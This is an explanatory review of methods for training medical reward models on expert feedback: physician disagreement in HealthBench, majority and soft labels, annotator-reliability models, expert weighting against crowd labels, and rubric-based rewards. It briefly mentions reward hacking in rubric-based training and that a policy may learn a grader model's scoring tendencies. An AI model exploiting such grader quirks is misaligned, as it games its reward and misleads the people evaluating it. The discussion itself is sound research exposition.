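The 2025 paper tests a way to detect unreliable labellers without knowing the right answers. Some of the tests use preference comparisons, but the unreliable labellers were simulated. Real experts who use AI for only some items may be harder to detect.

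Completely banning experts from using language models and web search isn't obviously right, since pharmacists, for example, look things up in their normal work. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, covers both tools. A developer who allows them should record the expert's first verdict, let her look things up, and then record her second verdict and the tools she used.

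### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, shows expert disagreement in unusual detail. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 conversations, in many languages, between a model and a patient or clinician. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail.

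Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in total, nearly ten per conversation. For the warfarin question, one criterion might be "warns against combining ibuprofen with warfarin". A grader model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

OpenAI also published physicians' judgements of whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs but only 34 criteria, all widely used. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

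Some of the agreement on the other 77.5% is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random at their usual rates. HealthBench's physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. With p_o at 0.775, kappa is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. This is approximate because it pools many different pairs of physicians, and a few cases had more than two physicians.

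Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the physicians had judged that half of the criteria were met, the same 77.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. Comparing kappas across tasks is therefore risky, and comparing different agreement statistics is riskier. For example, Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.80 to 0.83 among their reviewers, but they used Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale.

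A low agreement value also isn't enough to tell why annotators disagree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists untrained annotators, annotators who don't suit the task, unclear guidelines, and subjective questions as possible causes. Each needs a different remedy.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the disagreement by splitting up the variance of the met/not-met labels. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

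Only part of that 81.8% is disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also includes differences that physicians agree on, such as one answer containing a warning that another lacks. A kappa of 0.36 implies that roughly 36% of the variance is common to two physicians judging the same case. Subtracting the 15.8% for criteria leaves about 20% for these differences. Physicians reacting differently to the same answer or being inconsistent then account for something like 60% of the variance, still far more than leniency explains.

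#### Removing "bad" raters

Removing a few outlying experts is unlikely to fix disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

But the 2.4% only measures general leniency. A careless physician who marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time would look average. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate carelessness from a consistent but unusual opinion. Carelessness or inconsistency could account for a large part of the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined cases of atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

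The developer should therefore drop an expert for answering repeated items inconsistently or getting items with known answers wrong, not just for disagreeing with colleagues. Matching cases more closely to physicians' specialties might also help. The researchers found no effect in this study, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician received, so the result is inconclusive.

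#### Rewriting prompts

Missing information did make disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians' judgements had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases in dispute | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

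Disputes arose on 28% of prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and on 13.2% of clear prompts, so the odds of a dispute were about 2.55 times as high for the unclear prompts. For a separate label that covered only insufficient context, this odds ratio was smaller, at 1.56.

Surprisingly, medical ambiguity made no difference to how much physicians agreed. Perhaps they easily agree that a good answer should admit uncertainty when medicine has no settled answer. But when a patient hasn't mentioned his other medicines, they have to guess what he meant before they can judge the reply.

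Clearer prompts might prevent many disputes even though the prompt categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, because that figure measures how well the categories predict individual disputes. If clearer wording cut the 28.0% dispute rate to 13.2%, disputes in this part of the data would fall by nearly a third, from about 19% of cases to 13%. This estimate is optimistic, since nobody rewrote the prompts to test it, and prompts with missing context may differ in other ways.

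Adding the missing facts to a vague prompt is reasonable for a benchmark, but it can backfire in training data because real users will go on asking vague questions. If someone asks about ibuprofen without mentioning that he takes warfarin, the model should learn to ask what else he takes. The developer can keep the vague prompt and add a rule to the pharmacists' instructions, such as "prefer an answer that asks for missing information when it could change the advice". This gives the pharmacists a common standard and trains the model on the kind of question it will receive.

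The developer also can't easily predict which cases experts will disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas built predictors from features such as word count, and the best one scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In practice, the developer has to ask two experts about a case to find out whether they disagree.

### Majority votes and shared errors

The simplest way to settle a dispute is a vote. Suppose that three experts each pick the better answer with probability 0.8, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

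0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each expert picks the better answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three experts and 94.2% with five. Two such experts would agree on only 68% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.36 if A and B are equally often the better answer. A majority vote can therefore be useful even when kappa is modest.

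The developer can pay for two expert labels on each pair, and a third only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority labels as collecting three every time, because a third expert can't change the result once two agree. It takes an average of 2.32 judgements per pair instead of 3.

The gain depends on experts making independent errors, but experts often trained on the same textbooks. Suppose that on one question in ten, most of them learned the same outdated advice, so each is right only 20% of the time. On the other nine, each is right 86.7% of the time, which keeps individual accuracy at 80%. A majority of three is then right 86.7% of the time overall, and a majority of five 88.8%. With more experts, accuracy levels off at about 90%.

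On the outdated questions, voting makes the labels worse. One expert is right 20% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 10.4% of the time, because the vote usually overrules the one pharmacist who has read the new guidance. Agreement statistics don't reveal the problem, since experts who share an error agree with each other. When a dispute is about a fact, the developer should have someone check it against a current reference before counting votes.

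### Soft labels and models of annotator reliability

A majority vote turns a 2–1 split and a 3–0 result into the same label. A soft label keeps the difference by using the share of experts who chose A, written q below, as the training target:

L_soft = −q · log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) · log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

If two of three votes favor A, a soft label of 2/3 makes the loss lowest when A scores log 2 (about 0.69) higher than B. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can push the gap past 0.69. Training on the three votes as separate rows has the same effect as the soft label, except that the pair counts three times. If some pairs have two votes and others have three, the developer should average the loss within each pair, or the disputed pairs will get extra weight.

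Soft labels suit disputes in which both sides have a reasonable case. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar argument for benchmarks: keeping all the votes lets evaluators distinguish a model that was wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. But a soft label gives every expert equal weight. If one of three experts dissents because only she knows the new guidance, her judgement gets a third of the weight when it should get all of it.

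#### Estimating who is reliable

Some methods try to work out from the labels themselves whom to trust. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and so needs several labels per item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while they train the language model, and their method works even with one label per item. They assume that annotator i gives label y with probability

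P(y) = β_i · P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

where K is the number of possible labels, P_model(y) is the probability that the language model assigns to y, and β_i is the annotator's reliability. A β of 1 means that the annotator follows the model's distribution, which training is meant to bring close to the truth. A β of 0 means random guessing. Training adjusts the model and every β together, so labels from apparent guessers have little effect.

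REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points on three text-classification datasets with real crowd workers. On one of them, which is used to classify Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, the smaller model reached 66.6% accuracy with majority votes, 70.8% with every label kept as it was, and 73.1% with REALM. But Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which exaggerates the differences between annotators. On a fourth dataset, whose trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

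A panel of screened pharmacists is likely to resemble the trained raters more than the mixed crowd, so REALM may gain little there. REALM also comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to give a fixed label, and these experiments did not include preference pairs. The formula is easy to adapt by replacing the model's prediction with the Bradley–Terry probability and setting K to 2, but reliability is hard to estimate with only two options. An expert who picks A 60% of the time on a type of pair may be fully reliable but judging close answers (β = 1, probability 0.6), or she may be mostly guessing when A is clearly better (β = 0.2, probability 1.0). In one two-option test, REALM estimated an annotator's reliability at only 0.28 when the true value was 0.9, although it still ranked the annotators correctly.

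Small expert datasets make it harder to rank experts by accuracy. Even if the developer knows the right answers, an expert who gets 40 out of 50 pairs right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 91%, which is too wide a range to rank three good pharmacists.

#### Experts who seem to be reversed

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow for annotators whose labels point consistently in the wrong direction. Each expert k has a trust value α_k inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

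P(k prefers A to B) = sigmoid( α_k · (r_A − r_B) )

If A scores 1.0 higher than B, an expert with a trust value of α = 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 picks it 50% of the time, and one with α = −1 picks it 27% of the time. When an expert's trust value is negative, training reverses their labels and learns from the reversed labels.

Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the formula's predictions the same, so you can't tell from the labels alone whether three experts are right and one is reversed, or one is right and three are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal trust in every expert and no differences in reward, so that the first step of training follows the majority. In simulations, training found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, but the wrong direction in all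 200 runs with one reliable and three reversed.

They also trained simulated robots using four artificial experts, who each compared different examples. When one expert gave reversed answers, their method succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a goal, while treating all experts equally almost never worked. The advantage was smaller when that expert answered at random.

The loss could be used to train a language model's reward model with little change, since it only adds a multiplier to the usual formula. The experimental evidence is much less applicable to language models. The artificial experts had one fixed tendency, but a cautious pharmacist may disagree with her colleagues about acceptable risk and agree with them about doses, which a single trust value can't describe. Hosseini and colleagues point to related methods for language models, such as RE-PO, which estimates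 the reliability of annotators and the correctness of individual labels. These methods are a more natural starting point for text.

A human expert whose ratings are consistently opposite to her colleagues' most likely misread the form and thought that 1 meant "best". A negative trust value is a good reason to ask her about it. Automatically flipping her labels is much riskier, because a pharmacist who is right when all her colleagues are out of date would produce the same pattern.

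## Training on a few expert preferences alongside many crowd ones

Suppose the developer has 20,000 preference pairs from crowd workers and 200 from pharmacists, covering the same mix of medical prompts. Putting all 20,200 in one file and running DPO is easiest, but it wastes nearly all of the pharmacists' work. The developer could instead train on the 200 expert pairs alone, give them extra weight, or train on the crowd pairs first and the expert pairs last.

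The plans differ most on prompts where the two groups disagree. Suppose 5% of the prompts in each set ask about painkillers and blood thinners, and each prompt comes with one reassuring answer and one that gives a warning. Crowd workers pick the reassuring answer 60% of the time, while pharmacists pick the warning 80% of the time.

### How much weight the experts need

In ordinary training every pair counts equally, so the pharmacists supply 200 / 20,200 of the loss, or about 1%. If w is their share of the weight, the preference that best fits the combined labels is

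P(warning preferred) = 0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w = 0.4 + 0.4w

When w is 1%, the model learns a 40.4% preference for the warning, compared with 40% if the developer had hired no pharmacists. The model starts to prefer the warning only when w passes 25%, which requires counting each expert pair about 33 times. Counting each pair 100 times gives the pharmacists half the weight and the warning a 60% preference.

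The extra weight makes the result noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With expert pairs counted 100 times, this is 40,000² / (20,000 + 200 × 100²), or about 790.

| Plan | Experts' share of the weight | Learned preference for the warning | Effective sample size |
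|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 1% | 40% | 20,200 |
| Each expert pair counts 33 times | 25% | 50% | about 2,900 |
| Each expert pair counts 100 times | 50% | 60% | about 790 |
| Expert pairs alone | 100% | 80% | 200 |

A large effective sample size doesn't help if the labels favour the wrong answer, so the fall from 20,200 to 790 may well be justified. But the 790 covers all subjects, and only 10 of the expert pairs are about painkillers and blood thinners. On those prompts, the effective sample size is about 40. Even though pharmacists in general pick the warning 80% of the time, there is a 12% chance that at least four of the ten labels favour the reassuring answer. In that case, giving the experts half the weight doesn't shift the preference to the warning.

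Training on the expert pairs alone avoids the crowd's errors but discards the crowd labels' information about other subjects. Also, 200 pairs is far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao's team needed before a reward model did much better than chance. Training this way makes sense mainly for a model that has already gone through general preference tuning.

### Memorized pairs and personal habits

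The formula assumes that the model treats all prompts of one kind alike. A language model with billions of parameters can instead memorize the 200 expert pairs one by one, from wording that happens to distinguish the winners. It might then order every expert pair correctly and still rank the reassuring answer higher on a new question about warfarin.

Heavy weights make this more likely. If a developer multiplies the loss on each expert pair by 100 and draws random batches of 64 pairs, about half the batches contain no expert pair, and one or two expert pairs dominate each of the others. Training is steadier when expert pairs fill half of every batch. The policy then trains on each expert pair 100 times for every pass through the crowd data, which gives it many chances to memorize the pair. Once it has, the DPO loss on that pair is close to zero and the extra weight has little further effect.

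The model can also learn the pharmacists' personal habits. If four pharmacists label 50 pairs each, and their labels together get the same weight as 20,000 crowd labels, each pharmacist counts for as much as 5,000 crowd labels. If one of them dislikes bullet points, the model may learn to avoid them even in answers unrelated to pharmacy, such as those about inheritance tax.

Labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so 200 labels from four people contain less information than 200 labels from 200 people. The usual correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. With a correlation of only 0.05, 200 labels from four pharmacists carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, and 200 labels from 20 pharmacists about as much as 138. Hiring more pharmacists for fewer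 hours each therefore reduces this loss at little extra cost, as long as training them doesn't take long.

The developer can choose the weight by testing several values on expert pairs kept out of training. But with 50 such pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Fifty pairs are therefore enough to detect a model that has not learned the pharmacists' preferences, but usually not enough to choose between weights of 33 and 100.

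An alternative is to give the extra weight to agreement instead of credentials. *ResponseRank* trains a reward model on MultiPref to put larger gaps between answers when the annotators agreed more. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving is less impressive for a developer who has to buy four labels per pair to measure agreement. A worse problem for expert feedback is that when MultiPref's two experts reverse its two crowd workers, the vote is split two to two, and the method puts the least emphasis on those pairs.

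### Crowd pairs first, expert pairs last

In two-stage training, the choice of reference model affects how much the crowd preferences count, although there seems to be no weight to choose. DPO measures rewards relative to the reference model, so if the crowd-tuned model becomes the reference for the last stage, the rewards from the two stages add up. The crowd stage gives the reassuring answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The expert stage, if it runs until the loss stops falling, gives the warning a lead of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Overall, the warning leads by 0.98, which is a preference of 73%. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the last stage should end at the pharmacists' 80%.

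These figures are upper limits. With 200 pairs, the developer has to stop training early to avoid memorization, so the learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how far the preference moves, just as the weight does.

This order still has two advantages. If the last stage is short, the model is likely to keep most of what it learned from the crowd on subjects the pharmacists never saw. The pharmacists can also compare answers that the crowd-tuned model wrote, so they spend their time on the mistakes that remain. However, they can't start until the first stage has finished.

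A developer who worries that the last stage will damage other skills can mix some crowd pairs into it. Adding 200 random crowd pairs to the 200 expert pairs gives the pharmacists half the weight in that stage, without repeating any pair 100 times. Leaving out crowd pairs about painkillers and blood thinners would be sensible, since those labels proved unreliable in the pilot.

### Teaching assistants who tuned a feedback model

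Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, trained a model on preferences that experts expressed during their normal work. The experts were teaching assistants who wrote comments on students' answers in a university probability course. For each answer, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o and one from a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and could use one, edit one, or write a new comment.

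Choosing a suggestion produced one preference pair. Editing or writing a comment produced two, with the assistant's text preferred to each suggestion. After each assignment, the researchers ran DPO on the new pairs, an average of 1,408, and used the updated model for the next assignment. This training used no crowd labels, but it came after Meta had tuned the starting model to follow instructions.

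In a blind comparison then run on student answers the model hadn't seen, ten current or former course staff preferred the tuned model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%. In the other 3%, they thought neither was fit to send to a student. They also rated the tuned model's comments as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79. An earlier version, which had only learned to imitate past comments, scored 2.82, so the gain probably came from the DPO rounds, although these also gave the model new examples of good comments.

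The model may have learned a lot from those examples rather than from the assistants' choices. In the first round, assistants wrote their own comments for 71% of answers. Each of those produced two pairs, so an assistant's own words would have been the winner in about 83% of that round's pairs. A developer who copies the method but only lets experts pick A or B shouldn't expect the same result from the same number of pairs.

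Here too, the model could learn the personal habits of a few graders. One assistant graded each problem, and an assignment had two to four problems, so each round's pairs came from only a few people. The blind comparison is reassuring because its ten evaluators, a wider group, still preferred the tuned model. When they preferred GPT-4o, they often said the tuned model's comment was wordy or awkward.

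The course used the system in two offerings, with 330 and 289 students. Assistants still wrote most comments themselves in three of the four rounds without technical problems:

| Round | Wrote their own | Used the tuned model's | Used GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% |

After the first round, assistants chose the tuned model's suggestions more often than GPT-4o's, but their reliance on it did not rise steadily. The problems and graders changed between rounds, which may explain the fluctuations. The study didn't measure whether students learned more, and GPT-4o is now an old baseline.

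### Physicians' preferences as the last stage

The clinical-note study by Wang and colleagues used even fewer expert pairs, after a much longer preparation. The researchers first continued LLaMA-2's general training on hospital discharge summaries, then taught it to imitate notes written by Google's Gemini Pro. They then ran three rounds of DPO, always with Gemini's note as the winner and LLaMA-2's own as the loser, before using the physicians' preferences.

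The 147 conversations had two note sections each. If each section supplied one pair of best and worst notes, each round had about 300 pairs, close to the 200 in the running example. The researchers ran two rounds of DPO, with three passes through the data in each because there was so little of it. The current model wrote new notes for each round, so the physicians judged the mistakes it was still making.

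In the blind review of notes from 40 other conversations, 90.4% of ratings for the final model were "acceptable" or better. Physicians' own notes had a similar spread of scores, and Gemini's notes scored slightly higher than both on all three criteria.

The blind review didn't include the model from before it was trained on the physicians' preferences, so we can't tell from it how much those preferences helped. Two of the three physicians who gave feedback during training said that the notes contained fewer invented facts after one round, which is encouraging but only an informal impression. The earlier rounds with Gemini's notes had already changed the model's output a lot. In the assessment and plan section, for example, they raised a measure of word overlap with Gemini's notes from 0.31 to 0.52. Word overlap isn't quality, but the physicians were clearly correcting a model that already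 wrote decent notes.

Neither study varied the number of expert pairs. The teaching assistants' 1,408 pairs per round might have been far more than necessary, or 3,000 might have worked much better. Finding out would have required training on, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 pairs from the same experts and comparing the results.

### When a few good labels beat many weak ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, varied the numbers of good and weak labels, though on a simpler problem, two-way classification questions about subjects such as science and everyday reasoning. Good labels were the correct answers. Weak labels came from a much smaller model and, in the main tests, cost a tenth as much. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and the good labels last, and looked for the best mix at each budget, measured in the number of good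 labels it could buy.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

When the budget was very small, buying only weak labels worked best, because the money couldn't buy enough good labels to learn the task from. A mix worked best at medium budgets, and only good labels at large ones. At a budget of 257, the best mix was roughly 135 good labels and 1,200 weak ones.

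Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 good examples brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but weren't reliably enough for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the smallest number that OpenAI's tuning service accepted. If this pattern holds for current models, the budget at which buying only good labels is worthwhile should be lower now.

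At the same ten-to-one price ratio, 20,000 crowd pairs and 200 expert pairs cost as much as 2,200 expert pairs. Mallen and Belrose found that at budgets around this size, good labels should make up most or all of the data. So a developer who hasn't yet bought the crowd pairs might do better to spend much of that money on pharmacists.

A ten-to-one ratio isn't unrealistic either. The experts who compared answers for Szymanski's team received the equivalent of $3 per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for trained annotators who weren't subject experts. At those prices, 200 expert pairs cost $600 and 20,000 ordinary pairs cost $2,000 to $14,000. Specialists often charge far more than $3, but it's worth checking the total before assuming that experts are the expensive part of the budget.

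Adding more ordinary labels may also help very little. When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set, their reward model hardly improved, whereas adding filtered pairs did help. The result concerns filtering rather than expertise, but it is a good reason not to assume that 40,000 crowd pairs would be better than 20,000.

The classification results don't transfer directly to preference tuning. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the small model's labels were imperfect attempts at the correct answer, but a crowd worker may want something different, such as a friendlier tone. The experiments also used tasks with two possible answers, one of them correct, and Mallen and Belrose warn that open-ended tasks may be harder.

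### Using expert labels to relabel the crowd's pairs

If the developer already has the 20,000 crowd pairs, they can keep the prompts and answers and replace the labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, on at most 500 labelled pairs. They then used the probe to label more than 50,000 other pairs for preference tuning. Tuning on the probe's labels consistently worked better than tuning directly on the few labelled pairs. In most of their settings, it was also competitive with tuning on 50 to 100 times as many labelled pairs.

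A small language model can also label preference pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a 2025 study by Tao and Li, who trained a weak model on some labelled pairs and used it to label the rest. A stronger model tuned on those labels sometimes matched or outperformed one tuned on human labels.

This would turn the pharmacists' 200 labels into 20,200 and remove the weighting problem, but it would add no pharmacology beyond what the 200 labels and the labelling model already contain. If the probe learns that pharmacists like short answers, it will apply that preference 20,000 times, and so many consistent labels will make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The developer should have a pharmacist check a sample of the new labels, especially where they differ from the crowd's.

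Training on model-made labels can also make a model's answers more alike. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) moved models from one kind of text to another, such as from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. They made preference pairs for the new kind of text by always treating a larger model's answer as the winner. This greatly reduced the quality lost in the move but made the models' outputs much less varied. A medical chatbot trained this way might give every patient the same stock warning.

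### Choosing which items the experts see

The earlier calculation spread the pharmacists' labels evenly over all subjects. Suppose instead that all 200 expert pairs are about painkillers and blood thinners, where there are 1,000 crowd pairs. Each expert pair then has to count as only 1.7 crowd pairs, rather than 33, to flip the preference. Counting each expert pair five times gives the pharmacists half the weight on those prompts, with an effective sample size of about 670 instead of 40. Choosing the right prompts for experts to label helps far more than choosing the right weight, provided the developer knows where the experts and the crowd disagree.

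#### Learned routing

A router is a model that selects which items get the more expensive label. *Hybrid Preferences*, the 2025 paper by Miranda, Wang and colleagues that introduced MultiPref, is about learning which items to send to people and which to a language model. Routing between pharmacists and crowd workers is a similar problem. The developer collects both kinds of label on a trial set, then trains a model to predict from the prompt how much an expert label would help. The model ranks the remaining prompts by predicted benefit, and the developer buys expert labels from the top of the list until the money runs out.

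With only 18 reversals in a pilot of 200 pairs, a router with more than one or two features would mostly fit noise. In the HealthBench analysis, disagreement was also hard to predict from simple features. Even a router that did predict it could send the pharmacists many disagreements about formatting. At this scale, a plain rule such as "send every question that mentions two medicines" is probably better.

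If the pharmacists charge different rates, the developer also has to decide who labels what. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) treats this as an optimization problem in which the developer chooses the combination of questions and experts that gives the best tuned model within the budget.

#### Uncertainty

Another approach is to train on the crowd labels first and then send experts the items the model is least sure about. Mallen and Belrose tested this by buying good labels for the questions to which the model gave a probability closest to 50%. At a budget of 257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% for random selection, and the margins of error overlapped. At the other budgets in their main comparison, selecting the uncertain questions made no difference.

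A model trained on crowd labels is unsure where the crowd is split and confident where the crowd is consistent. If 95% of crowd workers prefer a dangerous answer, the model will be confident about it, and a pharmacist who is sent only the items the model is unsure about will never see it. She may instead get many close calls on which other pharmacists would disagree with her. Adding a few randomly chosen items to every batch would at least give her a chance to find the confident mistakes.

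#### Which two answers to compare

The developer can also choose the answers instead of the prompts. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, propose a method called AEPO. The model writes up to 128 answers to each prompt, and the method selects the two, A and B, that maximize

s(A) + s(B) − λ · u(A, B)

Here s is an answer's average similarity to the other candidates. The method uses it as a proxy for quality because an answer that resembles many others is less likely to be a fluke. The term u(A, B) is the similarity between the two selected answers, and λ sets how strongly the method avoids picking two that are nearly the same. The annotator then compares only the two selected answers.

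The researchers used reward models in place of human annotators and measured how often each tuned model beat the starting model, again according to a reward model:

| Dataset | Random pair of answers | AEPO (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| Harmlessness | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| Helpfulness | 61.5% | 62.1% |

The gain on the helpfulness data is too small to mean much, and a second reward model scored AEPO slightly below random selection on the same data. With no weight on diversity (λ = 0), AEPO did worse than random selection on AlpacaFarm, winning only 55.3% of comparisons, presumably because an annotator learns little by comparing two nearly identical answers.

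With real pharmacists, the similarity score could lead AEPO to show two dangerous answers. This may happen if the model usually tells people on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, because its most typical answers are then the dangerous ones. The pharmacist could only pick the less harmful of the two. The form should let her reject both and write a short correct answer, which would give the developer two useful pairs, as it did with the teaching assistants.

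## Turning expert-written rubrics into a reward

When a developer trains on a pharmacist's rubric for the warfarin question, a grader model checks each answer against her criteria, and a formula turns the results into a reward.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose she writes four criteria, and the grader checks one answer against them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | +5 | Yes |
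| Explains that the combination can cause serious bleeding | +3 | No |
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist about other painkillers | +2 | Yes |
| Suggests another anti-inflammatory drug, such as naproxen | −4 | Yes |

The score is the points earned, less penalties, divided by the positive points available:

(5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10

HealthBench uses the same rule, with points from −10 to +10, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025).

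The point values are themselves medical judgements. This answer scores 0.3 even though naproxen also raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. An answer that only told the user to ask a pharmacist would score 0.2. With a penalty of −6, this answer would score lower than the pharmacist one.

An answer that only suggested naproxen would score −0.4. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each answer's negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets single answers go below zero and limits only the average. This difference matters little for a benchmark, but raising each negative score to zero can remove useful information in training. If one answer scores −0.4 and another −0.1, the policy gets the same reward for both, even though the first is worse.

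Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, the average is 0.35, so the answer above, which scores 0.3, becomes slightly less likely. If the other answers were bad enough to bring the average below 0.3, the same answer would become more likely, including the part about naproxen.

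Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) normalize the score differently in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give points for avoiding a penalty, so the same answer gets 7 points out of 14, or 0.5. The two formulas always rank answers to one prompt in the same order, and GRPO cancels the remaining difference when it rescales scores within the group. But the same answer can score 0.5 in one paper and 0.3 in another.

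### Rubrics in place of an overall rating

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubric scores work as a training reward. They had about 20,000 medical prompts with reference answers but no rubrics, so GPT-4o wrote a rubric from each answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

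In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the points. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version worked best. A model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a grader with no rubric, but only slightly higher than one whose grader saw a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and evaluation, so the policy may also have learned some of that grader's scoring tendencies.

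A second experiment is more informative about experts. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which come with physicians' rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
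| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer beat plain ratings by 8.1 points, so most of the best result's 12.0-point gain came from breaking the judgement into parts. Adding reference answers gained the other 3.9 points, and Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. But physicians' own rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model derived from reference answers. A pharmacist might therefore contribute as much by writing one good answer as by writing a rubric, if a strong model turns her answer into criteria. Imitating the expert answers directly gave the worst result.

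Once experts have written the criteria, applying them is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria, in which grading for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the result.

### ClinAlign: physicians edit a model's rubrics

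If a model can write usable rubrics, a developer could pay experts only to correct them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 111 physicians in *ClinAlign*. They collected 103,575 prompts with competing answers from public datasets and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones.

The datasets came with a preference label for each pair, mostly from ordinary users. Three physicians relabelled every pair, and the majority choice became the consensus label. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average (55.2% plus a third of 44.8%). The physicians matched the original labels on only 60% to 64% of pairs.

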